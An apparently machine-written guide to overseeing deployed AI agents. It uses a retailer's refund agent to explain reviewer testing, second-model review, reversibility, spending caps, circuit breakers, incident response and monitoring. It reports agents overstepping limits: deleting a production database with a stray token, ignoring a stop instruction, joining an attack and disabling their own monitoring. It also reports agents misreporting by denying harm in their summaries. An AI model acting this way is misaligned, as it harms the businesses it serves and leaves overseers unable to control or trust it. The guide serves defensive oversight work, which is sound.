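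**Planting test errors** would let the retailer measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. It could add 60 drafts with known mistakes to the 3,000 escalated cases each week, which would take four hours. If reviewers caught 57, the retailer could be fairly comfortable with their work. If they caught 30, it would know that the number of remaining errors was closer to 600 than to 350. The software must block payment on these drafts even when a clerk approves them, and the mistakes must resemble real ones.

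In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 percent of the largest errors but only 29 percent of the smallest, so a test made up of obvious errors would overstate how well reviewers perform. They also often recognised a bad rating without changing their own. The retailer should therefore record the final outcome of each test case, as well as whether the clerk expressed doubt.

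*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests testing AI companies' internal monitoring in a similar way, by planting flaws and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the people. It also suggests timing each stage from the agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a review, and from the review to a fix. Such timings would show the retailer whether its clerks were slow or cases were waiting in a queue.

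**A time budget** for each case keeps reviewers from rushing as volume grows. At four minutes a case, one reviewer can handle 525 cases a week. If escalations rose to 4,500 a week at Christmas, six reviewers would have only 2.8 minutes for each. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can go unnoticed until something fails, because people still appear to be reviewing. To keep the four minutes, the retailer could let customers wait longer, bring in more clerks or give the agent fewer cases.

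The evidence that extra time helps reviewers is limited. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not change how often experts gave up a correct judgement, but it made their errors larger. Allowing four minutes per case also doesn't ensure that reviewers pay attention for that long. The time budget should therefore limit how many cases a reviewer receives, but reviewers should be able to close easy cases early.

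**Rotation** is plausible but less well tested. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people should take breaks from approving requests, but the experiment did not test whether breaks restore attention. The retailer can't schedule breaks by the same number of requests, because coding requests come much faster than refund cases. At four minutes each, 50 refund cases would take more than three hours. The retailer could start by moving clerks to other work every two hours and check with the planted errors whether this helps. If that other work includes settling refunds without the agent, the clerks also keep the skill they need to spot its mistakes.

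### A second model as reviewer

A model can check every case within seconds, without the fatigue that affects human reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), and its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a person would have raised the total only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, although a more attentive person might have added more.

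Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version of auto mode, in which a model reviewed the agent's actions in two stages. A fast first stage flagged anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasoned about the flagged actions. The reviewing model received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It didn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the results of tool calls, which could contain prompt injection. As a result, it sometimes lacked context and couldn't tell, for example, whether the agent had looked up a job number or made it up.

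That version wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be between about 8 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic says the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. Its later experiment does not contradict this, because the testers were not reviewing carefully.

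Deployers often have little choice about which decisions a person reviews. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that in commercial agents, the main alternative to frequent permission requests is often a model that reviews actions automatically and gives the user little control. Deployers should at least find out what information that model receives and test it on their own cases.

The greatest weakness of checking an agent's decisions with a second model is that both may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, and that the overlap is larger between accurate models and between models from the same developer. As models improve, their remaining errors may therefore become harder for another model to catch.

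Buying the reviewer from a different supplier may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of automated judge. The two kinds tended to be wrong on the same cases, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the other judges. Combining judges helped little.

The retailer most needs to catch confident errors, because the agent doesn't escalate them. Suppose a second model reads the 7,000 unescalated cases and flags half of the 200 errors along with 2 percent of the 6,800 correct drafts. Clerks would have 236 more cases to review, about 16 hours of work, and could correct up to 100 errors. If the two models shared most of their mistakes and the second flagged only 20 errors, clerks would have 156 more cases to review and could correct at most 20 errors.

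More models can still help with some tasks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. But Litvak did not count false alarms, which also add up when several systems review the same work.

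An omission in a refund case might be a missing tracking date or a second customer record that the agent never opened. A reviewing model that receives only what the agent collected is unlikely to detect the omission. To reduce this risk, the retailer can use ordinary software to check that every required fact is present and give the reviewing model direct access to the authoritative records for the case. Clerks should also check a random sample of the refunds that both models accepted. A weekly sample of 350 from the 7,000 would take about 23 hours and contain about ten errors if the second model had caught none of the agent's 200 misses.

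## How can an agent's failures be kept small and reversible?

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud company that stored the database, responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

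According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to manage web addresses, but it also permitted deletions. The agent sent one request, which deleted the production data and the backups on the same volume within nine seconds.

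Railway confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine, and that the deletion took effect immediately with no way to undo it. Crane is the main source for the staging task and the credential mismatch. When he asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this a confession, but a model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match what happened.

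Crane and Railway give different accounts of the token and the backups. Crane writes that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but admits that setup did not make the choice obvious. Crane could find no usable backup less than three months old. Railway says it also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

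Neither Crane nor Railway states how long the service was down. Many reports mention a 30-hour outage, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* and an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), but this seems to be a misreading of Crane's statement that more than 30 hours had passed since the deletion. By the time he wrote this, he had restored the service from the three-month-old backup. His customers were working again but lacked recent bookings, which he was helping them rebuild from payment records and emails.

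On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back*, 2026). Railway says it recovered everything. A month later, the security company Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) still described some of the data as permanently lost, probably because it relied on earlier press coverage.

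| Step | Whose account | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in staging set out to delete storage | Crane, and Railway agrees that nobody had asked for a deletion | A test environment with no route to production |
| It found a powerful token in an unrelated file | Both, though they disagree about whether narrower tokens existed | A token limited to web addresses, kept where the agent cannot read it |
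| One request deleted the production volume | Both | A delay before deletion, or approval by a second person |
| The backups disappeared too | Crane, while Railway says it had other copies | A recent backup in a separate account |
| Full recovery took about three days | Both, from the dates of their statements | A restore procedure that staff had practised |

A sealed test environment, a token with narrower permissions or a delay before deletion would each have saved the data on its own. Railway already delayed deletions by 48 hours when customers made them through its website, but not when software sent the request directly. It has since extended the delay to direct requests.

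### Which actions can be undone?

The same deletion was therefore reversible for two days through one route and immediately final through another. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether they can be undone. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. A **reversible** action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse (deleting it). A **compensable** action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make up for it, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee. An **irreversible** action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, has no remedy at an acceptable cost. The scheme draws on 1987 database research on the "saga", a long transaction split into steps, each paired with a step that compensates for it.

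Zhai and colleagues argue that only different tools, not a better model, can make an agent's actions easier to undo. This follows almost directly from their definitions, and a better model would still take fewer wrong actions. But the argument is useful to deployers, who often can't improve the model but can add a delay or a cancellation function, as Railway did.

Researchers disagree about how to classify common actions. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction, while *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts every sent email as irreversible. For the retailer, it depends on the content, since a second email can correct a wrong refund amount but can't undo the leak of an address. Similarly, the retailer can cancel a pending refund and can ask for a mistaken one back, but *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a completed financial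 settlement as irreversible. A mistaken refund will be irreversible in practice if the recipient has spent the money and won't reply.

| Action by the refund agent | Class | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a note to a customer record | Reversible | Keep the earlier version for rollback |
| Approving a refund that has not yet gone out | Reversible | Hold the payment for a few hours |
| Paying the wrong card | Compensable if the recipient cooperates | Cap the amount and require a second approval above it |
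| Emailing the wrong refund amount | Compensable | Compare the email with the payment record, and send a correction if they differ |
| Emailing one customer's address to another | Irreversible | Block the email before it leaves |
| Deleting an order history | Irreversible without a backup | Withhold the permission and keep an independent backup |

Test environments and dry runs catch errors before they affect anyone. In a dry run, software works out what an action would change without carrying it out. If the agent is supposed to correct one customer's return reason but the dry run shows that 4,000 records would change, the software can block the action and alert a person.

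Delayed execution gives people time to find an error that those checks missed. If the agent makes 50 payments an hour and the retailer holds each for four hours, about 200 are waiting at any moment. Staff who find a fault within four hours of its start can cancel every payment it caused. The delay is useless if nobody looks at the payments or if the agent can release them itself. A second approval is also useless if the agent can give it, so Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete, such as one sent to a person's phone.

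Rollback, which means returning a system to its state before an action, is harder when several systems are involved. If the agent corrupts the order database at noon and staff restore the copy from midnight, they also erase 12 hours of correct work by clerks. The restored database no longer shows the 600 refunds paid since midnight, so the agent might pay them again. PocketOS had this problem after Crane restored the old backup. Its newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment service Stripe kept billing them. The retailer should compare the restored orders with the payment system before letting the agent resume. It can avoid much of this trouble by saving the old value with each change, so that staff can reverse only the agent's changes.

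A reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it, as *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) points out. If the agent wrongly closes a customer's account, the customer cannot order until somebody reopens it. *Task-State Governance* also warns against an undo button that appears to reverse more than it can, and proposes a screen that marks the effects that cannot be undone.

Deployers should not assume that an agent comes with ways to limit or undo its failures. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory and stored state, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It found mechanisms for undoing outside effects, such as payments, in even fewer.

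### How large can the loss become?

The retailer can estimate the most it could lose before somebody stops the agent:

Exposure = value per action × actions per hour × hours until stopped

If an agent may refund up to $200 at a time, makes 50 refunds an hour and runs for two hours before someone notices a fault, it could lose at most $20,000. This assumes that every refund is wrong and as large as possible. If the average refund were $60 and one in ten were wrong, the loss would be $600.

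A runaway loop, in which an agent repeats a step without end, increases both how fast the agent acts and how long it runs before anyone notices. If an agent with a $200 limit per payment makes 1,000 payments an hour and no one finds the loop for 12 hours, the exposure is $2.4 million. The agent needs no new permission for this, since each payment is within its limit.

Halamish and Tokarev list several loops that ran up large computing bills. Three of them cost $47,000 each, including one in which software made 2.3 million calls to an outside service over a weekend. These three may be versions of the same story, since the sums are identical. In another case, a coding agent spent $4,200 in three hours by retrying a task, with no mechanism to stop it.

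**Rate limits** restrict how many actions the agent can take in a given time. With a limit of 60 payments an hour, the loop could pay out at most $144,000 in 12 hours. **Spending caps** restrict the total value of those actions. Fifty $60 refunds an hour come to $3,000, so a cap of $5,000 an hour would leave room for normal variation and reduce the maximum 12-hour payout to $60,000.

A faulty agent under a rate limit or cap keeps running, only more slowly. A **circuit breaker** halts the agent automatically when it reaches a set limit and keeps it halted until a person restarts it. If each payment is $200, a breaker that trips at 100 payments in an hour stops the loop after six minutes and $20,000. One that trips at $5,000 of spending in an hour stops it after 25 payments, in a minute and a half.

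These limits have to apply to all agents together, because ten agents capped separately at $5,000 an hour could spend $50,000 an hour between them. The payment system, or other software that the agents cannot change, must enforce the limits. The accountable owner will sometimes need to raise them, for example before post-Christmas returns, and should set a date for restoring the old limits.

Limits on speed and value do not catch slow faults. If the agent overpaid every customer by $5, the retailer would lose $250 an hour, or $42,000 a week, without the agent reaching any of the limits above. The retailer also needs breakers for unusual patterns, such as repeated refunds to one card, a refund larger than the price of the returned item, or a sudden rise in refusals. Clerks who check a sample of the agent's decisions can catch some of the faults that nobody anticipated.

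Some harm, such as emailing customers' details to strangers, has no dollar value to cap. The same formula still helps if you count the people affected instead of dollars.

### What happens to half-finished work?

Telling an agent to stop is unreliable because the agent has to read the message and obey it. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. Withdrawing the agent's authority in the payment system works whether or not the agent follows instructions. The stop must also cover queued payments, scheduled tasks and any other agents the first one has started.

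Stopping an agent suddenly can cause new errors. A refund involves at least three actions: paying the customer, marking the order as refunded and sending an email. If somebody stops the agent right after the payment, the order is still not marked as refunded, and the agent may pay again when it restarts. *Rebooting Microreboot*, which concerns repairs to large software systems, gives programmers three choices for interrupted work: reverse the completed steps, run a compensating step for each, or stop and leave everything as it is.

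If a correct refund is interrupted, finishing it makes more sense than taking the money back. The agent can log each step before attempting it, so that staff or ordinary software can see which cases were open and complete them. Each refund should also carry a unique number that the payment system accepts only once, which prevents a second payment even if the log is incomplete. If a payment request gets no reply, software should check in the payment system whether the payment went through before trying again.

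The retailer can also set up two ways to stop the agent. In an orderly stop, the agent takes no new cases but finishes the ones it has begun. In an emergency stop, it halts every action at once, and staff sort out the open cases afterwards. An orderly stop suits a planned update, but an emergency stop is better if the agent may be paying strangers, because further payments would do more harm than a few unfinished cases.

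Researchers have begun to automate undoing agents' actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which prepares compensating actions when it sets up a task and runs them in reverse order if the task fails, and STRATUS, in which a separate agent keeps a list of executed actions to undo. SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the compensating actions, so these can be wrong too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with agents that were working at the same time. Undoing can also affect people's work. If the refund agent saves a wrong address and a clerk corrects it, restoring the address from before the agent's change would erase the clerk's correction.

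### How one agent's error spreads to others

Errors are harder to contain when other agents act on them. Suppose 40 customers in a week report that the carrier broke their lamps, and the refund agent records all the lamps as defective. A purchasing agent sees 40 defects and stops ordering the lamp. Another agent demands a credit from the manufacturer, and a third removes the lamp from the website. Each agent acts sensibly on the information it received, and because their actions agree, the original error looks well confirmed.

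The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a hypothetical failure that spreads further. A small flaw in how agents share tasks makes them repeatedly replan and hand work to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then fail and produce invented results, which others accept as true. One of these agents selects a harmful outside tool, which inserts its own instructions and compromises another agent.

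**Validation between stages** means checking one agent's output before another acts on it. Ordinary software can check that a value has the right format and falls in a plausible range, but "defective" is a valid return reason, so that check would miss the lamp error. The purchasing agent also needs the value's source. If the refund agent must attach the customer's words or the carrier's damage report, software or a second model can compare the label with that evidence. The retailer can also mark return reasons as unconfirmed until warehouse staff inspect some of the lamps, and let the purchasing agent pause an order on unconfirmed reasons but not cancel it.

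A further check, such as a second model that reviews refunds, adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first, so it should use different evidence. The retailer also needs a list of the agents that use the refund agent's output, because it has to pause them when it halts the refund agent.

Agents can also influence one another through connections that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents in separate environments meant to be isolated. Some agents given an impossible task found the others through a shared software store and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

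*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) recreated the beginning of this incident with 70 agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Half of them could not finish their task because they lacked a key. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for the key, but no agent posted when the file listed a read-only service instead. In another version, the instructions forbade messages to other agents, and 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That version also told the agents about scoring, which the original reports do not mention, and no agent that lacked a key obtained one in any of the runs. Still, the result suggests deployers should remove a shared channel they don't want agents to use, because a rule against it may not work.

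### How to respond to an incident

Suppose a change to the refund agent's instructions takes effect at 9 pm, and the agent starts refunding whole orders when customers return a single item. The duty manager notices at 11 pm, after 100 payments.

She stops the agent by withdrawing its authority to pay, cancels pending payments and sends new requests to a queue for clerks. By 8 am, the queue holds about 540 cases. The retailer should plan for this backlog so that she doesn't hesitate to stop the agent.

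Before anyone corrects the instructions, staff save the logs, the affected records and the exact versions of the model, instructions and tools. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents be unable to write to their logs, and that a person review any request to delete them. Staff should not rely on the agent's own summary. Wang and colleagues found that an agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. With GPT-5.6-luna, this happened in 18 of 49.

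Staff then search for affected cases, starting from the time of the change because the first complaint may come days later. They compare each refund with the price of the returned item and find 30 overpayments. They also check whether finance reports or other agents have used the wrong amounts.

To repair the damage, staff correct the records and decide which payments to reclaim. If the 30 overpayments average $40, they total $1,200. Reclaiming one might take 15 minutes, or $6 of a clerk's time at $24 an hour, but asking a customer to return money after the shop's mistake also damages goodwill, so the retailer might reclaim only the larger sums. A person should approve the repairs, and staff should test any automated correction on a few records before running it on all of them.

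It is safer to have someone other than the agent repair its mistakes. Abdelwahab warns that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse. This seems to be rare among reported incidents, since Wang and colleagues found only two out of 199 in which the harm grew out of an agent's attempt to recover from an error. But the retailer has just learned that its agent misunderstands refunds, which is reason enough not to trust it with the repairs.

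The person responsible for warnings tells customers, finance and any authority that must be notified by law, as agreed in advance. Before the agent restarts, staff restore its earlier instructions, which fixes its future behaviour but does not reverse the payments it has already made. They run the 30 affected cases and a sample of ordinary ones several times in a test environment. The agent can then restart with tighter limits. At 10 payments an hour, the exposure over two hours is $4,000.

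The retailer should rehearse these steps before a real failure. A drill might show that the duty manager can stop the agent but not cancel the waiting payments, or that nobody has ever restored the order database from its backup.

### What do collections of incidents show?

Several groups collect public reports of agents causing harm. Their counts should not be added together, because their methods differ and well-known cases appear in more than one collection. One such case is from 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted a production database.

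*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records, which remained after duplicates were merged among 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, news and court records. A second person checked every record and its labels. In 92 of the records, a system failed without any attacker, and 87 of these failures caused actual harm.

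Wang, Alam and colleagues used AI agents to search the web in six rounds and check each of 253 reports against its most detailed source. They corrected 76 reports and found two that the sources contradicted. Of the 199 incidents that met their criteria, 72 caused harm in real use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common harm was data loss (32 cases). The most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 cases) and unchecked authority (21 cases), where the agent took a high-impact action that a human process would have limited or required someone to confirm. The PocketOS incident fits both descriptions.

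Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products, but only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm in real use. Attackers may have kept their successes quiet, so prompt injection isn't necessarily a minor risk. But a company that tests only for attacks would miss most of the reported harm.

Halamish and Tokarev collected 7,246 records from databases, news and online forums, sorted them with Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 relevant cases, 188 of them without an attacker. Deletions were the largest group, at 65. Their three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither 344 nor 188, so the totals need some caution.

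None of these collections gives a failure rate, because nobody has counted the agents in use or the actions they took. Fifty reported deletions would be far more alarming among 1,000 agents than among ten million. Companies also keep many failures private and seldom announce that a control has worked. A rising count may therefore reflect more agents or more reporting, even if each agent fails no more often than before.

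Comparisons within a collection can mislead too. In the registry by Kumar and colleagues, 54 percent of the events involving fully autonomous language-model agents caused actual harm, compared with 8 percent of those where a person had to approve actions. This difference doesn't show that approval works, because most records in the approval group came from researchers who had found a weakness before it hurt anyone, and only two came from actual attacks or failures. Kumar and colleagues warn against using their data to judge controls. Their employer sells security products for agents and Cyera sells data security, so both companies have an interest in publicising such incidents.

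Wang, Alam and colleagues learned more about causes by rebuilding 96 of the incidents in simulated systems, each with the reported danger and usually also without it. Five models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 percent of sessions with the danger and in at most 1 percent of sessions without it. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, completed 63 of the simulations and caused harm in 12 percent of sessions on them, compared with 15 to 35 percent for the other five models on the same simulations. The rates with the danger present don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work either, because the researchers put a known danger in every one of those sessions.

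In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) selected 695 incidents involving chatbots or more autonomous agents from two public repositories, after checking their sources. They sorted the failures into 12 types, all of which occurred at both low and high autonomy. With more autonomy, harm more often reached people who had never used the agent, or came from an action that nobody could undo. The researchers conclude that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how the deployer sets up the agent, as well as on the model.

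### What containment costs

Containment can make an agent slower and less useful. Wang, Alam and colleagues tested several defences in their simulations, then changed the attack or the dangerous action to get around some of them. The table adds up their results for the five models.

| Defence | Sessions with harm | After changes to get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a monitoring model | 26 of 198 | 6 of 15 |
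| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of allowed actions and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 98 of 352 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from and where it goes | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 |

User confirmation prevented all the harm, but GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 with no defence. The two groups contained different tasks, so the true effect of confirmation on task completion may be larger or smaller. The simulated user also approved only what the task had asked for, while human reviewers often miss dangerous requests. Data tracking also prevented all the harm, and it let most tasks finish.

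Checks on tool calls failed more often after the changes because many depended on the form of an action. One, for example, blocked certain web addresses but not the same data at another address. A cap on total spending should be harder to get around, because the total is the same however the agent words the request.

A simpler measure is to warn the agent about specific dangers as it works. In simulations where models had repeatedly caused harm, Wang, Alam and colleagues added a note after every tool result that named the danger and its consequence, for example that running the tests would delete the production database. Harm fell for all five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one of 40 sessions, but some other models still did so in up to 62 percent. With a neutral note of the same length, the models caused harm in 83 to 98 percent of sessions. This method is also limited to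 dangers that someone already knows about.

A circuit breaker can greatly reduce the retailer's losses from a runaway loop while delaying few customers. If such a loop has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, a breaker that reduces the exposure from $2.4 million to $20,000 is worth up to $23,800 a year. If the breaker also trips unnecessarily once a month and takes two hours to reset each time, about 1,440 of 520,000 customers a year wait longer than they should.

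Holding every payment for four hours affects far more people, but many would not notice because card refunds often take days to arrive anyway. Clerks should be able to release a refund early for a customer who needs the money that day.

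## How is trust in an agent kept justified after launch?

People's trust in an agent can change independently of its trustworthiness, which is how well it performs. If a vendor replaces the refund agent's model, the agent may get worse while people still trust it. Clerks may also stop trusting an agent after one embarrassing mistake, even though it works as well as before.

Trusting the agent too little wastes it. If clerks recheck all 10,000 refunds a week, the retailer pays for the agent and still pays 19 clerks. The clerks may also check less carefully as approval fatigue sets in. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, warns about this fatigue too.

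People often trust an agent too much after a good month. Suppose nobody reports a serious error in March, so the head of customer service ends the checks in April. The March record is evidence about that month's customers, returns policy and model, any of which may change. Many errors can also go unreported. At 200 unescalated errors a week, the agent makes 800 in four weeks, and if most are polite refusals, few customers will complain.

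How much clerks trust the agent must also depend on the kind of case. Of the 3,000 drafts they receive each week, 800 are wrong. Clerks could change 800 drafts, which would suggest about the right level of trust overall, and still miss 400 errors and wrongly change 400 correct refunds. They would do better if they knew that the agent is good at unopened returns and poor at gift cards.

### Expanding in stages

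The retailer can give the agent more powers only as evidence accumulates that the agent can be trusted. The figures in this plan are illustrative. A serious error still means paying the wrong person.

| Stage | Evidence needed to enter | Limit | Step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: the agent drafts answers that nobody sends, while clerks handle the cases | The pilot results, and a drill in which the owner stops the agent without help | Read-only access to 1,000 random live cases a week | The agent reads records outside the current case |
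| Draft: a clerk approves every refund | 3,000 observed cases with no serious error and at least 90% right | 2,000 drafts a week | Two drafts in four weeks contain serious errors |
| Act on small refunds: the agent pays up to $30 alone | 10,000 drafts with no serious error | 3,000 payments a week, with a four-hour hold on each | Two payments in a week go to the wrong person, or two audits in a row find too many errors |
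| Widen: the agent pays up to $200 alone | 30,000 small refunds with no known serious error | 7,000 unreviewed cases a week, while clerks keep refusals and suspected fraud | The same conditions as for small refunds |

These numbers come from the retailer's tolerance of about one serious error a week. Ten thousand clean drafts put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.03 percent, or roughly one wrong payment among 3,000 small refunds. Thirty thousand clean refunds lower it to 1 in 10,000, or less than one among 7,000 cases. Nobody reviews most of the small refunds, so for errors to become "known", software has to compare every payee with the order, and staff have to follow up every report of missing money.

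Small refunds may also be easier than large ones, so clerks should keep approving the agent's drafts for larger refunds while it pays small ones alone. That gives the retailer evidence about both before it raises the limit. The whole sequence takes at least 18 weeks, three times as long as the pilot.

The retailer should write down these conditions before it sees any results. Otherwise a manager eager to proceed may dismiss one serious error in 3,000 cases as a fluke, although it raises the upper bound from 10 serious errors a week to about 16. Repeating the test until a batch has no serious errors can also mislead. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, a batch of 3,000 cases would have only a 5 percent chance of being clean, but a team that tried ten batches would have a 40 percent chance of at least one clean result. The retailer should count every case since the agent last changed, including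 those in failed batches.

Pausing or limiting access to an agent is easier while few people depend on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

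### What to monitor

After launch, the retailer needs several measures, because each can mislead on its own.

| Measure | What a change may mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, such as the share of requests refunded, refused or reopened | A jump in refusals may come from a faulty date field | The totals can stay level while wrong payments and wrong refusals both rise |
| Overrides, meaning drafts that clerks change | A rise may mean that the agent has got worse | A fall may only mean that the clerks are tired |
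| Complaints | Several similar ones suggest a specific fault | They arrive late, and customers who received too much rarely complain |
| Cost per case | A rise from 20 to 35 cents may mean that the agent is repeating steps | A cheap case can still be wrong |
| Random audits of unreviewed cases | More errors mean that the agent or the escalation rule has got worse | A small sample can miss the change |

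Of these, only random audits measure errors in cases nobody has otherwise reviewed. In some teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, a second model scores its confidence in each answer. Experts receive the low-scoring answers, and the team also checks a random share of the high-scoring ones.

Suppose clerks audit 200 of the 7,000 unreviewed refunds each week, which takes about 13 hours. If 200 of the 7,000 contain errors, the clerks should find about six on average. If errors double to 400, they should find 11 or 12. But the count varies by chance from week to week, so the retailer has to choose how many errors will trigger an alarm.

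| Errors that trigger an alarm | Weeks with a false alarm when nothing has changed | Chance that one week's audit catches a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 6% | 71% |
| 11 or more | 3% | 60% |
| 12 or more | 1% | 47% |

With the alarm set at 11, the retailer would miss a doubling in the first week 40 percent of the time, and each further week it went undetected would bring another 200 wrong decisions. The chance of catching it would rise to 84 percent within two weeks and 94 percent within three. A weekly audit of 400 cases, with the alarm at 18, would catch the change in the first week 88 percent of the time but take 27 hours. The retailer could instead keep the smaller audit and check 400 more cases only after an alarm, before deciding whether to step back.

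Smaller changes are harder to catch. If errors rose by half, the 200-case audit would trigger an alert in only about one week in four. Combining several weeks of results helps, because four audits together should find about 23 errors at the old rate and 34 at the new one.

Rare, serious errors need a different check. If ten of the 7,000 refunds went to the wrong person, the audit would have only a 25 percent chance of including any of them. Software can check all 7,000 by comparing each payee with the order.

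These calculations assume that auditors recognise every error in the cases they review. If they missed a third, they would find about four in a normal week and eight after errors doubled, and the alarm would rarely go off. Auditors should decide each case before they see the agent's answer, to guard against automation bias.

Monitoring also has to be outside the agent's control, because it fails if the agent can change it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that, during routine work, agents running on its models had weakened the systems monitoring them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). In the refund process, the payment system should supply the record of payments, and software that the agent cannot edit should pick the audit sample and send the alerts. That software should also raise an alarm when data stops arriving, because a week with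 monitoring switched off looks much like a week without problems.

### Drift and model upgrades

Drift is a change over time in the cases, data, tools or model that alters how well an agent performs. For example, people return gifts in January without an order number, a carrier starts using "complete" for parcels left with a neighbour, or the payment company changes how it reports a failed transfer. None of these changes involves a decision about the agent, so nobody may think to test it.

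A model upgrade is a more visible change. Pan and colleagues found that newer models can break working agents, even though people tend to expect an improvement. This is because a team adjusts its instructions, software and tests to how one model behaves, and a better model may behave differently. For example, a team might have told the old model to "always look for a reason to approve" because it was too strict. A new model that follows instructions more closely could approve almost everything.

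An upgrade can make the results worse even when it raises accuracy. Suppose a new model reduces the refund agent's errors from 1,000 to 800 a week but is more confident about its mistakes. Previously, 800 errors went to clerks and 200 went straight to customers. Now 400 go to clerks and 400 go straight to customers. If the clerks leave 150 cases wrong each week, as before, customers receive 550 wrong decisions a week, up from 350. The retailer therefore has to set the confidence threshold again for each new model.

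| What changed | What to retest |
|---|---|
| Model | All test cases, several times each, along with the confidence threshold, resistance to prompt injection and cost per case |
| Instructions | The cases the edit was meant to affect, and a random sample of the others |
| Tool or data source | The meaning of each field, the agent's permissions, and what happens when the tool fails |
| Returns policy | Cases on either side of the new rule, after staff have corrected the expected answers |
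| Reviewers' screen or workload | The share of planted errors that clerks catch |

The retailer needs a set of cases with known answers for this. Several teams in the production study began with a small set of questions and agreed answers, then added examples from real use after experts had checked them. The retailer could also add every error an audit or complaint uncovers, so that no later version repeats it unnoticed.

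Comparing the old and new models on the same cases saves work, because clerks need to examine only the cases where the answers differ. Running both models on 1,000 recorded requests would cost $400. If they disagreed on 60, a clerk could review those in four hours. The new model might be right in 45 of them and the old one in 15. That would be a clear gain overall, but if all 15 involved gift cards, the retailer should send gift card requests to a clerk until someone fixes the problem.

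Recorded requests can't show how customers will respond to the new model's questions. The retailer can therefore send 5 percent of live cases to the new model at first and keep the old model ready to take over. The retailer can't rely on the old model forever, because suppliers eventually retire their models.

Some changes come without notice, as when the vendor in the $60 lamp case moved its customers to a new model. Running fifty fixed test cases every night would cost $10 and might reveal such a change by morning. The tests would not detect a change in what customers ask for, so the retailer still needs the weekly audit.

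### How people's supervision changes

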